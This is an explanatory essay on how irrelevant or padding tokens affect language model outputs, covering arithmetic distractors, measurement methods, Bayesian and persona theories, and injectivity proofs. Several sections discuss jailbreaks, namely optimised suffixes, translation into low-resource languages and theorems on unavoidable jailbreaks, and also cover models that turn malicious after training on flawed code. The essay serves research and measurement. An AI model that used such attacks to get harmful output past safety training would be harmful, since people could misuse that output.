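# When Irrelevant Tokens Change a Language Model's Behaviour and When They Do Not

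## Irrelevant tokens and how their effect is measured

A large language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and continues it piece by piece. Prompts often contain material that has no bearing on the right response, such as a leftover paragraph, some padding or a passing remark. Sometimes this material changes what the model produces. Researchers have studied when this happens in school arithmetic, in long documents and in tests of whether a model will help with something harmful.

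*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses as an illustration a problem in which Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will turn 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The answer is 24. A person would still answer 24 if the problem also mentioned that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age, if a row of a hundred dots followed the question, or if the prompt ended with an unreadable string of word fragments, brackets and punctuation, of the kind that automated search produces. A model may not. A string of the last kind, placed after a harmful request, can also make a model comply when it would otherwise have declined.

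### From prompt to response

Language models process text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Model families split text differently. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) found that one four-digit number made five tokens for some models and three for others, so a hundred tokens can be a different amount of text for different models. After the last token of the prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities form its output distribution. The software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token.

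A language model turns a prompt into an output distribution through a series of processing steps called layers. Each token has a long list of numbers, its activations, which every layer updates. Attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer has many attention heads. A head scores the current token and those before it, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to average the information stored at those tokens.

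Because the attention weights add up to one, any added token takes some weight away from the rest. It also shifts the positions of all the tokens after it. An extra token therefore almost always changes the calculation at least slightly. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) measured the effect on the output and found that irrelevant or random context lowered the score of the correct next token by a small but statistically significant amount in all but one of the models tested.

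Chat assistants use chat template tokens, which are fixed markers that separate the system's standing instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies. The response begins right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Irrelevant text can sit in different places relative to these markers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put it in an extra user message before the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, put filler tokens, fixed sequences such as the numbers from 1 to 100, inside the assistant's turn. An optimised suffix, a string that automated search has tuned to produce a chosen response, comes at the end of the user's request.

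The other addition is safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A response that declines a request is called a refusal. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses "jailbreak" to mean a prompt built to get around these safeguards and obtain what the system would normally refuse to provide.

### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

Studies mix three senses of the word, and some of their apparent disagreements come from this.

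In one sense, added text is irrelevant if a human reader judges that it leaves the correct answer unchanged. Shi and colleagues used this test when they built their collection of arithmetic problems, checking by hand that each inserted sentence did not affect the standard solution.

Tokens can also be irrelevant in the sense that they carry no information about the particular question. Baherwani and colleagues call their filler irrelevant for this reason, since the same sequence accompanies every question. The row of dots is irrelevant in both senses. The remark about Claire's father is irrelevant only by the human test, because someone wrote it to fit that problem and its characters. An unreadable string can be irrelevant in the second sense or not, depending on whether a search shaped it around a single request or looked for one sequence that works on every input, as *Universal Adversarial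 Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) did for whole datasets.

In the remaining sense, text is irrelevant if the model doesn't use it. Reading the string can't settle this, so researchers have to compare outputs with and without it, or intervene inside the model. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to see whether the behaviour carries over. Masking stops other tokens from attending to the string. Probing trains a simple classifier to predict something, such as the correct answer, from the activations. Probing gives the weakest evidence of use because, as Baherwani and colleagues point out, a model may hold information that it never uses.

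A string can be irrelevant to people, identical for every question, and still affect the model. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) appended fixed sentences to 225 mathematics problems. One sentence advised the reader always to save at least a fifth of their earnings, which would neither help nor hinder a person solving a coin-flipping problem. Yet it multiplied the error rate of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason step by step, by 1.7, and that of a smaller model derived from R1 by 1.94. The remark about how much cats sleep, which gave the paper its title, is a weaker example. According to the abstract, it more than doubled errors, but the breakdown by trigger gives factors of only 1.0 and 1.24 for unrelated trivia.

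These error rates were very low to begin with, so the multiples are based on few mistakes. An experiment with pure nonsense gives firmer evidence. Zhang and colleagues generated ten long passages of pseudo-words by combining letters at random, and placed the same ten before every question. With the nonsense added, a model usually got some questions wrong that it had usually answered correctly, and the reverse happened with other questions.

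It helps to describe a string separately from its effect. Added tokens are inert if they leave the output distribution practically unchanged, and steering if they change it enough to alter the model's answers or conduct. Some tokens fall between the two, measurably shifting the distribution without changing any answer. These labels hold only for a given model, set of prompts and position in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that the changes on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Knowing which questions a nonsense passage disturbs in one model is therefore almost no help in predicting which it disturbs in another.

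### Four measures

The most common measure is the change in accuracy, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly with the added text minus the percentage without it. It is easy to interpret but coarse, because an answer counts only as right or wrong.

A finer measure is the loss in log-probability of the right answer. If the model gives the right answer probability *p* without the extra text and *q* with it, the loss is log(*p*/*q*), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A loss of zero means no change, 0.69 means the probability has halved, and 2.3 means it has fallen to a tenth. Liu used this measure to compare a short prompt with longer ones and found one kind of neutral filler to be roughly inert, with a median loss of 0.004 nats at 32,000 tokens, a drop in probability of under half a percent. The measure requires access to the model's probabilities, and its values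 are hard to compare across models that split the answer into different tokens.

A small shift in probability can change a model's answer when the margin, the chosen answer's lead over its nearest rival, is close to zero, but not when the margin is large. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about models compressed to save memory, where the share of decisions with margins near zero determines how many decisions change.

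The third measure is the share of answers flipped, which counts changes in both directions. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* after noticing that compressed models could match the original's accuracy while getting different questions right. The invented example below shows how an irrelevant string can also change which questions a model gets right without changing its accuracy. The model answers each of six questions 20 times without the string and 20 times with it. Its usual answer in each condition is the one it gives in more than half the runs.

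| Question | Right, alone | Right, with string | Change in share right | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | stays right |
| B | 19 | 7 | −0.60 | right to wrong |
| C | 16 | 9 | −0.35 | right to wrong |
| D | 8 | 15 | +0.35 | wrong to right |
| E | 5 | 16 | +0.55 | wrong to right |
| F | 2 | 2 | 0 | stays wrong |

The string changes the usual answer on four of the six questions, and question B goes from nearly always right to mostly wrong, but overall accuracy barely changes, from 70 correct responses in 120 (58.3%) to 69 (57.5%). Zhang and colleagues define two quantities that measure changes overall accuracy can miss. Instability is the average size of the change per question, ignoring its sign, which is 0.31 here. Worst-tail degradation is the average drop among the worst-affected questions, by default the worst tenth.

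Real results show the same pattern, though with fewer flips. In the pseudo-word experiment, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 had an accuracy of 78.0% on MMLU-Pro and a net change of 0.0 points, but its instability was 4.3 points and the worst-affected tenth of questions lost 19.7 points on average. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a larger example from two compression methods. Their accuracies differ by 0.58 points, but 17.66% of the answers differ in correctness, 9.12% one way and 8.54% the other. This shows how many changes a net score can hide, although it doesn't measure the effect of irrelevant text, because the prompts were unchanged.

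For harmful requests, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that draw out the forbidden behaviour. Because models sometimes comply with the plain request too, this rate alone is little evidence of what the added text did. Maple and colleagues gave eight models 264 hazardous prompts, each in unmodified and attacked form. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the unmodified prompts to 18.65% for the attacked ones. The 7.57-point difference is a better estimate of the attacks' effect than the 18.65% rate. In three of the larger models the rate fell, possibly because they reacted to the attack's appearance rather than to the request inside it.

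A person or program must also decide which responses count as successes, and responses do not divide neatly into refusals and compliance. A model may open with a warning and then give the instructions anyway, or sound cooperative but offer nothing usable. Maple and colleagues therefore score separately whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when measured by a check for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model graded the substance of the responses. When they reviewed 50 final responses from one of their models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

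Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a judge is an imperfect stand-in for the standard researchers care about, and that two success rates are comparable only if they are valid measurements of comparable quantities.

### Controls

The simplest safeguard is pairing, which means testing the model on the same questions with and without the string. If the two conditions use different questions, a difference in difficulty can be mistaken for an effect of the added text. Pairing is also necessary for counting flips. Shi and colleagues extend the idea with macro accuracy, which counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every version of it, whichever irrelevant sentence the problem contains.

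Pairing does not show which property of the string mattered, because any insertion adds content, lengthens the prompt and shifts later tokens. To isolate the effect of content, a test needs a comparison string of equal length in the same place. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) tested whether written guidance on data analysis helped a model by replacing it with equally well-organised guidance on arranging an office-supply station, matched to within 1% of the token count. For an unreadable suffix, the natural comparison is a random string with the same number of tokens. If both have the same effect, that effect does not depend on the particular suffix. The position of the relevant sentence also matters, and Liu holds both it and the total length fixed while changing only the surrounding text.

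Studies neglect repeated sampling more often than any other control. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying only the temperature and the random seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received different labels (refusal, partial help or compliance) on different runs. Even at temperature zero, about 5% to 12% did, partly because of rounding differences in the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent. An experimenter who ran each prompt once without a suffix and once with it would wrongly attribute some of these changes to the suffix.

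Zhang and colleagues account for chance variation by collecting 20 responses per question in each condition and estimating a noise floor. They draw sham "before" and "after" groups from the plain responses alone, compute the instability between them, and subtract it from the raw instability. For gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, the raw instability was 6.5 points and the noise floor was 2.2, so about a third of the apparent effect was noise.

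The requests with and without the suffix must also get the same number of tries. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance, which grows to about 60% over 90 tries. They also sampled 100 responses from Llama 2, an older open model, to each of 50 unaltered harmful requests. Their stricter judge found at least one harmful response for half of the requests, but none when the model answered each request once. A suffix with no effect could therefore look powerful if it got 100 tries and the plain request got only one.

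The same arithmetic applies to the mathematics triggers. Rajeev and colleagues report that R1 failed on 4.5% of problems when an error under any of three triggers counted as a failure, three times its ordinary rate of 1.5%. But this way of counting gives the model three chances to fail on each problem. The paper does not make entirely clear whether 1.5% is the error rate of a single run. If it is, three runs of the unmodified problem would produce at least one error up to 4.4% of the time, and the combined figure is hardly evidence of an effect. The separate figures for each trigger are not inflated in this way.

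## The view that irrelevant tokens change nothing

One theory of language models suggests that text with no bearing on the answer will not change the output. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of documents. Every document has unobserved features, which statisticians call latent variables, such as its author, subject and genre, and these affect all of its tokens. Inferring them helps prediction, because a recipe and a court judgment continue differently after the same word. According to the theory, a trained model behaves roughly as if it inferred the latent variables from the prompt and then predicted what usually follows. Text that is independent of the latent variables would not change the inference, and so would not change the prediction.

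### The argument from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the correct response to new evidence. After reading some text, multiply the prior odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the text if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a prompt so far supports a 10% probability that its writer wants a joke answer, or odds of 1 to 9, and the writer then types a row of dots. If writers who want a joke answer and writers who want a serious one are equally likely to type the dots, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%.

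Suppose instead that a joker is 1.05 times as likely as anyone else to type a single dot. One dot then raises the probability of a joker to 10.4%. A model that treated each of 100 dots as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 1.05 a hundred times, a factor of about 131, and end up at 94%. This is wrong because once somebody has typed ten dots, an eleventh is likely whoever they are. The model should use the probability of each token given all the tokens before it, and for the later dots that ratio is close to 1. Padding is therefore harmless only if the model's conditional probabilities are good, since an error of a few percent per token, always in the same direction, is enough to reverse a conclusion.

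Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, wrote the theory down for language models, calling the latent variable a concept:

*p*(output | prompt) = ∫ *p*(output | concept, prompt) · *p*(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model's prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by each concept's probability given the prompt. To leave the prediction unchanged, added text must be equally probable under every concept, given the rest of the prompt, and must not affect the output directly once the concept is fixed. A row of dots could meet the first condition but not the second, because the most likely continuation may be another dot.

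### What the original theory proves

Xie and colleagues wanted to explain in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Such prompts are unlike real biographies, which do not jump from one person's nationality to the next person's name. Xie and colleagues asked whether a model could still infer the right concept.

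In their mathematical model, each pretraining document comes from one concept, which fixes the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each). A prompt consists of independent examples from one concept, with a delimiter such as a line break between them. The delimiter is the nearest thing in the theory to an irrelevant token, and the proof does not treat it as free. It assumes that no delimiter is much more likely under one concept than under another, and it charges any remaining difference as an error:

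ε_delim = 2(log *c*₂ − log *c*₁) + log *c*₄ − log *c*₃

Here *c*₁ is the lowest probability of moving to a delimiter under the right concept, and *c*₂ is the highest under any other. The constants *c*₃ and *c*₄ bound the probability of a delimiter at the start of a document. The theorem guarantees the best possible prediction, in the limit of many examples, if each example carries more evidence for the right concept than the delimiter error plus a similar error for the example's unnatural start. If a line break could be up to twice as likely under a wrong concept, and *c*₃ equals *c*₄, the delimiter error is 2 log 2, or 1.39 nats per example. When a prompt falls short of this condition, longer examples help because they add evidence without adding delimiters, but more examples do not, since each brings another delimiter. The theorem therefore shows that a model can tolerate slightly misleading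 separators when the relevant text is informative enough.

In the same paper, Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial data built to fit the theory, and even these were sensitive to things that should not have mattered. The researchers took ten sets of four examples and tried all 24 orders of each. The examples were drawn independently from a single concept, so their order carried almost no information about it, yet accuracy varied by 10–40% between orders. In another setting, the network did worse with a few examples than with none, which the researchers attribute to the distracting structure of the prompt. Networks also failed on prompts from concepts absent from their training data, a case the theory excludes by assumption.

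Later work has clarified when the formula holds. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, call it the latent posterior model. It is exact for a network trained on sequences from a known two-step process (draw a task, then generate text from it) with unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation. Real networks only approximate this. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that adaptation to context follows from next-token training and needs no special mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as amortised inference: training leads the network to produce roughly the answer Bayes' rule would give, without applying the rule to an explicit prior. This is efficient on familiar kinds of task, and it reflects whatever assumptions the training mixture contained.

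This dependence on the training mixture affects which tokens count as irrelevant. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, studied predictors of coin flips, for which they could find the best prompt by trying every one. Suppose the training sequences came equally from two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 70%, and a user wants the predictor to imitate the second. By their formula, a prompt of ten heads in a row leaves a probability of about 0.0004% on the wrong coin, compared with 0.3% for the more natural-looking prompt of seven heads in ten flips. The better prompt looks less like the task, and the user would have to know about the first coin to see why it works.

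A string that a human reader judges irrelevant may therefore still be statistically dependent on the latent variable in the training data, and outsiders do not know the training data of commercial models. This also makes the theory hard to refute, because if a strange string changes a model's behaviour, a defender can always reply that the string must have been informative. The theory is testable only when its defender names the latent variable in advance, as in the next two versions.

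### Concept and query

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) adapted the idea to jailbreaks. They divide a prompt into a concept, its information content, and a query, the wording that asks for it. For example, a tutorial on making a cake is a concept. "Tell me how to" is a query, as is a longer framing that places the request in an imaginary world without rules. Their central assumption is that the concept alone determines which responses have a probability above zero, and the query affects only how probable each of those responses is. If some wording did give new responses a probability above zero, they would count part of that wording as belonging to the concept.

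Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with a refusal 99.9% of the time and with usable instructions 0.1% of the time. The user then adds a string that conveys nothing about the subject, and the probabilities become 60% and 40%. In the concept-and-query framework, the string has added no content, because both kinds of response were already possible. A jailbreak like this is consistent with the framework, which requires only that irrelevant text leave the list of possible responses unchanged. It contradicts the Bayesian argument, which implies that irrelevant text leaves the probabilities unchanged too.

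This can happen only if safety training leaves the harmful responses on the list. Su and colleagues assume that it does, and cite experiments that drew harmful responses from aligned models just by changing how the software samples tokens. The repeated sampling of Llama 2 described above also supports this assumption, because it produced harmful responses to unaltered requests.

Their theorem treats a model's probabilities over *n* possible responses as a point in a space. In one region of the space, the harmful zone, harmful responses have a total probability of at least some small threshold. An attacker can choose a query that moves the point by at most a distance ε. The probability that a jailbreak exists is then at least

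1 − γ_s(1 − Φ(*a*_ε))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity *a*_ε grows with the attacker's reach and with the number of harmful responses relative to safe ones. The factor γ_s measures how densely safety training packs models into the part of the space that the attacker cannot reach. If it packs them very densely, γ_s is large, the bound can drop below zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Su and colleagues title the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", which is stronger than the bound supports without that condition.

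The theorem also takes as given how far an attacker can move the model's probabilities. It does not explain why one string moves them a long way while a random string of the same length usually fails to produce a jailbreak. In the paper's experiments, one model with standard preference training complied with none of 100 harmful AdvBench requests when asked directly, but with 47% when an optimised suffix followed the request. The standard method keeps a model close to what its earlier version would have answered, even for harmful prompts. Su and colleagues instead kept it close to what the earlier version would have answered if a safety reminder came before the prompt, so that more of the possible responses are safe. This lowered the suffix's success rate only from 47% to 38%.

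### Context as evidence about a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use a different latent variable, the character who is speaking. On this account, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies the user reads. Prompts and training examples are both evidence about what the Assistant is like.

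The best support comes from training. Models that learn to insert security flaws into code without being asked can later express a wish to harm people. This effect disappears if the training prompts ask for flawed code, even though the code is the same. The request explains the flaws without a malicious writer, so the code stops being evidence of malice and the likelihood ratio moves back towards 1. Marks and colleagues also cite a study in which some kinds of conversation, such as emotional ones, moved a model's activations away from the region typical of the Assistant and made its behaviour less like the Assistant's.

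The persona account predicts that irrelevant text should not change the model's behaviour. A row of dots after an arithmetic problem is no evidence about the Assistant's honesty or skill, so the answer should stay the same. An unreadable string after a harmful request should not matter either, but some such strings do produce compliance. Marks and colleagues list these strings among their "complicating evidence". They doubt that the model represents the Assistant as more willing to help a user who types one. They suggest instead that the strings exploit bugs in the underlying network that distort its portrayal of an unchanged character, much as intoxicating an author would distort the author's characters. The search that finds these strings looks for one that makes the reply open with agreement. After such an opening, a consistent character would go on to comply, so the persona account applies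 again from that point.

That division of the event is plausible, and the persona account can explain why a reply that begins "Sure" continues as it does. But it doesn't explain the crucial step, which is why a meaningless string made the reply begin that way, and it can't be used to predict which strings will. Marks and colleagues say they do not know how complete their account is.

### Text that might have been relevant

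So far the argument has assumed that the model can tell which text is irrelevant. A prompt may contain an outdated instruction, or a passage meant for a different task, and nothing marks it as such. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, work out what an ideal learner should do in this case. They give a task description a reliability *p*, the probability that it is about the right task. The learner's starting point is then a mixture,

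*p* · *Q*_desc + (1 − *p*) · *Q*₀

where *Q*_desc is the range of tasks that the description suggests and *Q*₀ the range expected without it.

They apply this to linear regression, in which a task is a list of *d* unknown coefficients and a description supplies a guess at each. Before seeing any worked examples, the ideal learner multiplies the guesses by *p*. With five coefficients, a very precise and fully reliable description is worth about 106 worked examples. A 10% chance that it is irrelevant lowers this to about 4.7, and extra precision hardly helps. When little else is known about the task, the description is worth at most *p*²*d* examples. Worked examples help the learner judge whether the description applies, so after 100 of them its value recovers to 83.5.

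In this model, irrelevant text can change even an ideal learner's predictions, contrary to the view that such text is inert. A learner that gives a description 90% credence follows it most of the way, including when it is irrelevant. In the regression model, a very precise description of the wrong task raises the expected squared error in those cases by a factor of 1 + *p*², or 1.81, compared with no description. Correct Bayesian reasoning thus protects a model only from text that it can recognise as irrelevant. When the model is unsure, such reasoning minimises the average loss but still allows higher losses in some cases.

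Small networks trained on this task came close to the ideal, but they treated descriptions as being as reliable as those in training. Networks trained with 10% irrelevant descriptions kept discounting descriptions even when all of them were reliable, and got only 60% of the available benefit. Pretrained language models were told the precision and reliability in the prompt, but they made far too little use of precise descriptions when they answered immediately. With step-by-step reasoning, most of them closely matched the ideal learner's error.

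Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested the Bayesian prediction that *P*(*H* | *E*) should equal *P*(*H*) when evidence *E* is irrelevant to a hypothesis *H*. They asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, questions about science, trivia and school mathematics, either alone or with a supporting passage from another question in the same collection. With the added passage, accuracy fell in all six combinations of model and subject, and average stated confidence fell in five. On science questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 67% to 53% and its confidence from 85% to 71%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 73% to 70%, a difference of six questions out of 200.

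A defender of the theory could answer that the passage appeared where evidence normally appears, so an ideal learner would also have given it some weight. This answer only partly works, because a learner that reads a passage about a different question should usually be able to tell that it does not apply. The stronger model's smaller losses fit the idea that better models come closer to the ideal, but two models, both from 2024, are weak evidence for a trend.

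A more general objection is that language models may not be Bayesian learners at all. *AutoElicit* (2024), a study of language models as substitutes for expert judgement, reports evidence from other researchers that these models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. The property means that if the learner extends a sequence with its own predictions, its forecast for later items stays the same on average, because text it generated itself contains no new information about the world. If a model violates this property, its average forecast shifts in response to uninformative text, which the theory rules out.

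### Why no token is strictly inert

A mathematical result also contradicts the claim in its literal form. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely leave a language model in different internal states, meaning the activations at the last token of the prompt. A function is injective if it never sends two inputs to the same output.

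The theorem covers transformers that read from left to right, the standard design of current language models, with a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. Its main assumptions are that every component is real-analytic (a very strong kind of smoothness), that the starting parameters are random draws from a continuous distribution, and that training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1.

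The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the model's parameters. Because this function is real-analytic, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. A single setting of the parameters that gives the two prompts different final states rules out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by making an attention head attend to the first token where the prompts differ. They then show that if the initial parameters are drawn from a distribution with a density, the probability of landing in this set remains zero after gradient descent. Exceptions exist, but they have to be constructed deliberately, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same initial activations.

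The output could still have been the same, because different internal states can produce identical probabilities. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) extended the proof to the output probabilities with a small change. The last step of the calculation is also real-analytic, so they needed only one parameter setting that gives the two prompts different probabilities, and they describe how to build it. Adding a single dot therefore almost surely changes the output distribution.

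Both results apply to real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers store activations with limited precision, so the theorem must have exceptions on an actual machine. A final state made of 4,096 16-bit numbers has at most 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once prompts reach roughly 3,900 tokens, so some prompts must share a final state.

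Such coincidences are still hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no matches. They then added every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no matches. Storing the models' parameters in 4 or 8 bits produced none either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) rounded the activations instead and found no matches at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

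However, the theorem puts no lower limit on the size of the difference, so a change in the thirtieth decimal place would satisfy it. The claim that irrelevant tokens change nothing therefore has to become the claim that they change too little to matter. Some filler meets that standard, as Liu's neutral text did.

Hu and colleagues found a change that is hard to see but easy to measure. They gave a model a standing instruction to love a certain animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. Although the instruction had nothing to do with the numbers, the same model predicted the resulting numbers better with the instruction (an average loss of 0.410) than without it (0.523). Using only the numbers, their method recovered an instruction that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts.

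A change of this size is harmless in a list of arbitrary numbers, but it can matter on questions with narrow margins. Zhang and colleagues found that their nonsense passages still changed how often models answered particular questions correctly when shortened from 10,000 tokens to 10. For OpenAI's gpt-5.4, accuracy on the worst-affected questions kept falling as the passages grew to 10,000 tokens, while for gpt-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Random vocabulary tokens and more natural kinds of irrelevant text had similar effects and affected some of the same questions.

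## The view that irrelevant text distracts

Nonsense passages changed some of gpt-4.1's individual answers but not its overall accuracy. Distractors, which are readable sentences that seem relevant to the answer but are not, usually lower accuracy. According to the distraction view, language models do not reliably separate the facts a solution needs from similar ones, so irrelevant names and quantities end up in their reasoning. The view predicts that accuracy falls further when distractors more closely resemble the needed facts. The Bayesian account predicts the same when a model has no sure way to tell which text is relevant, so it is hard to tell whether the model failed to select the right facts or made a reasonable guess.

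### One added sentence

A 2023 experiment by Shi and colleagues set the pattern for later ones. They took 100 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K collection and used templates to add one irrelevant sentence to each. The sentences varied in whether they shared the problem's topic, whether they mentioned someone connected with its characters or a stranger, and whether their number was close in size to the problem's numbers or very different. In a problem about Jeanne's fairground tickets, for example, the added sentence gave the distance her neighbour rides to the bus station every day, or a stranger's shoe size. The combinations produced 58,052 altered problems, and the main tests used a sample of 4,000.

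The main model was Codex, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family. With chain-of-thought prompting, in which a worked example shows the model how to reason in steps, it solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every tested version of only 6% of the problems, but this is a strict standard because each problem appeared in about 40 versions.

The 95.0% baseline is probably too high, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. The same prompt solved only 60.3% of a wider sample from the collection. Lucky successes on the original wording may not recur after a change, so even a harmless rewording would probably have caused part of the 22.6-point fall. Comparing distractors with one another avoids this problem. Accuracy was 63.1% with sentences on the problem's own topic and 80.7% with sentences on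 another topic. Familiar names also lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, and similar-sized numbers lowered it by 4.4.

A distractor can cause an error even when the model doesn't use it in the calculation. In one problem, Maria buys bars of soap that cost $8 each and last two months, so she spends $48 in a year. The distractor was a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months. When prompted to split the problem into smaller questions, Codex wrote that Maria bought soap every ten months and answered $960. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, it didn't use the ten, but it left out the fact that a bar lasts two months and answered $96.

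### Stray numbers and related facts

Most of those templates contained a number, so the experiment could not show whether the numbers or the sentences caused the harm. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, tested 13 models with two kinds of unrelated sentence: general facts without numbers, drawn from a list of 20, and sentences from other GSM8K problems, which typically included quantities. They added at least one sentence and at most twice as many as the problem contained. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models on GSM8K, in percent.

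| Model | Original | One sentence, no numbers | One sentence, numbers | Twice the problem, no numbers | Twice the problem, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 97.41 | 97.04 | 95.74 | 96.74 | 93.93 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.09 | 94.01 | 84.46 | 90.21 | 67.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.93 | 84.84 | 77.41 | 71.57 | 57.16 |
| gemma-2-2b | 63.53 | 55.42 | 47.46 | 39.58 | 11.98 |

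Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, lost 51.55 points, the largest loss in the study. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, lost 3.48 points under the same treatment. On harder problems from a 2025 mathematics competition (AIME25), o3 fell from 88.67% to 80.67% when the irrelevant text contained numbers and to 84.67% when it did not.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of numbers, because a sentence from another word problem, unlike a general fact, also brings in new characters and part of an unfinished story. The paper's illustration isolates that effect better than its main experiment does. It adds either that a man keeps running for exercise or that he runs 60 metres in each sprint, so the two sentences differ in little besides the number.

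In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise many such tests for using distractors that are too easy to spot, such as the humidity of a pet shop in a problem about cats. They prefer details that fit the story. In one of their problems, Albert buys two large and two small pizzas, and the text also states how many slices a medium pizza has.

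Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, tested distractors of this closer kind in Bangla. If a girl has 18 pencils and gives away 10, a related-entity distractor would be the number of pencils her brother has, an orthogonal-attribute distractor would be the weight of each pencil, and a null-effect distractor would be a purchase she planned but never made. The altered problems contained 2.7 distractors on average. Error rates were highest for related entities, at 46–94% across groups of models, compared with 24–81% for attributes and 27–86% for null events. On one of the two problem sets, the accuracy of a small ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 3B, fell from 53.7% to 13.0%.

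Reasoning models did better, but distractors still hurt their performance. On the same set, Qwen 3 8B fell from 81.1% to 66.9%, while its average response grew from 1,802 tokens to 3,534. Averaged over all the problems, it used about five times as many tokens as ordinary models, though much of this extra use was present even without distractors.

Al Nazi and colleagues then trained models to write each problem as a graph. Each quantity is a node, which the model marks as relevant or as a distractor, and a program computes the answer by following the links back from the final result. A 12-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4% across all the problems and used 359 tokens per problem, while Qwen 3 8B scored 71.4% and used 3,128. An ablation gives more direct evidence on the distraction view. When an earlier version of the graph model did not mark distractors, its score fell from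 65.4% to 60.4% on the altered problems in one set, but by only 0.6 points on the originals. Marking distractors therefore helped mainly on the problems that contained them, as one would expect if poor selection of quantities causes part of the loss in accuracy.

### Noise around the question

In practice, irrelevant text often comes as a whole document or an old conversation. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models questions from 11 datasets and added a random document, a random chat history or a "hard negative", a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.4% on clean prompts, 72.0% with either kind of random text and 69.8% with hard negatives. On AIME25, its score fell from 87.7% to 81.3% with random documents and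 83.2% with hard negatives, so resemblance to the question made no consistent difference on that test. In two tests that require combining facts from several documents, random text lowered its score by at most three points, but hard negatives lowered it by about 50, because in these tests the added passages can compete with the evidence.

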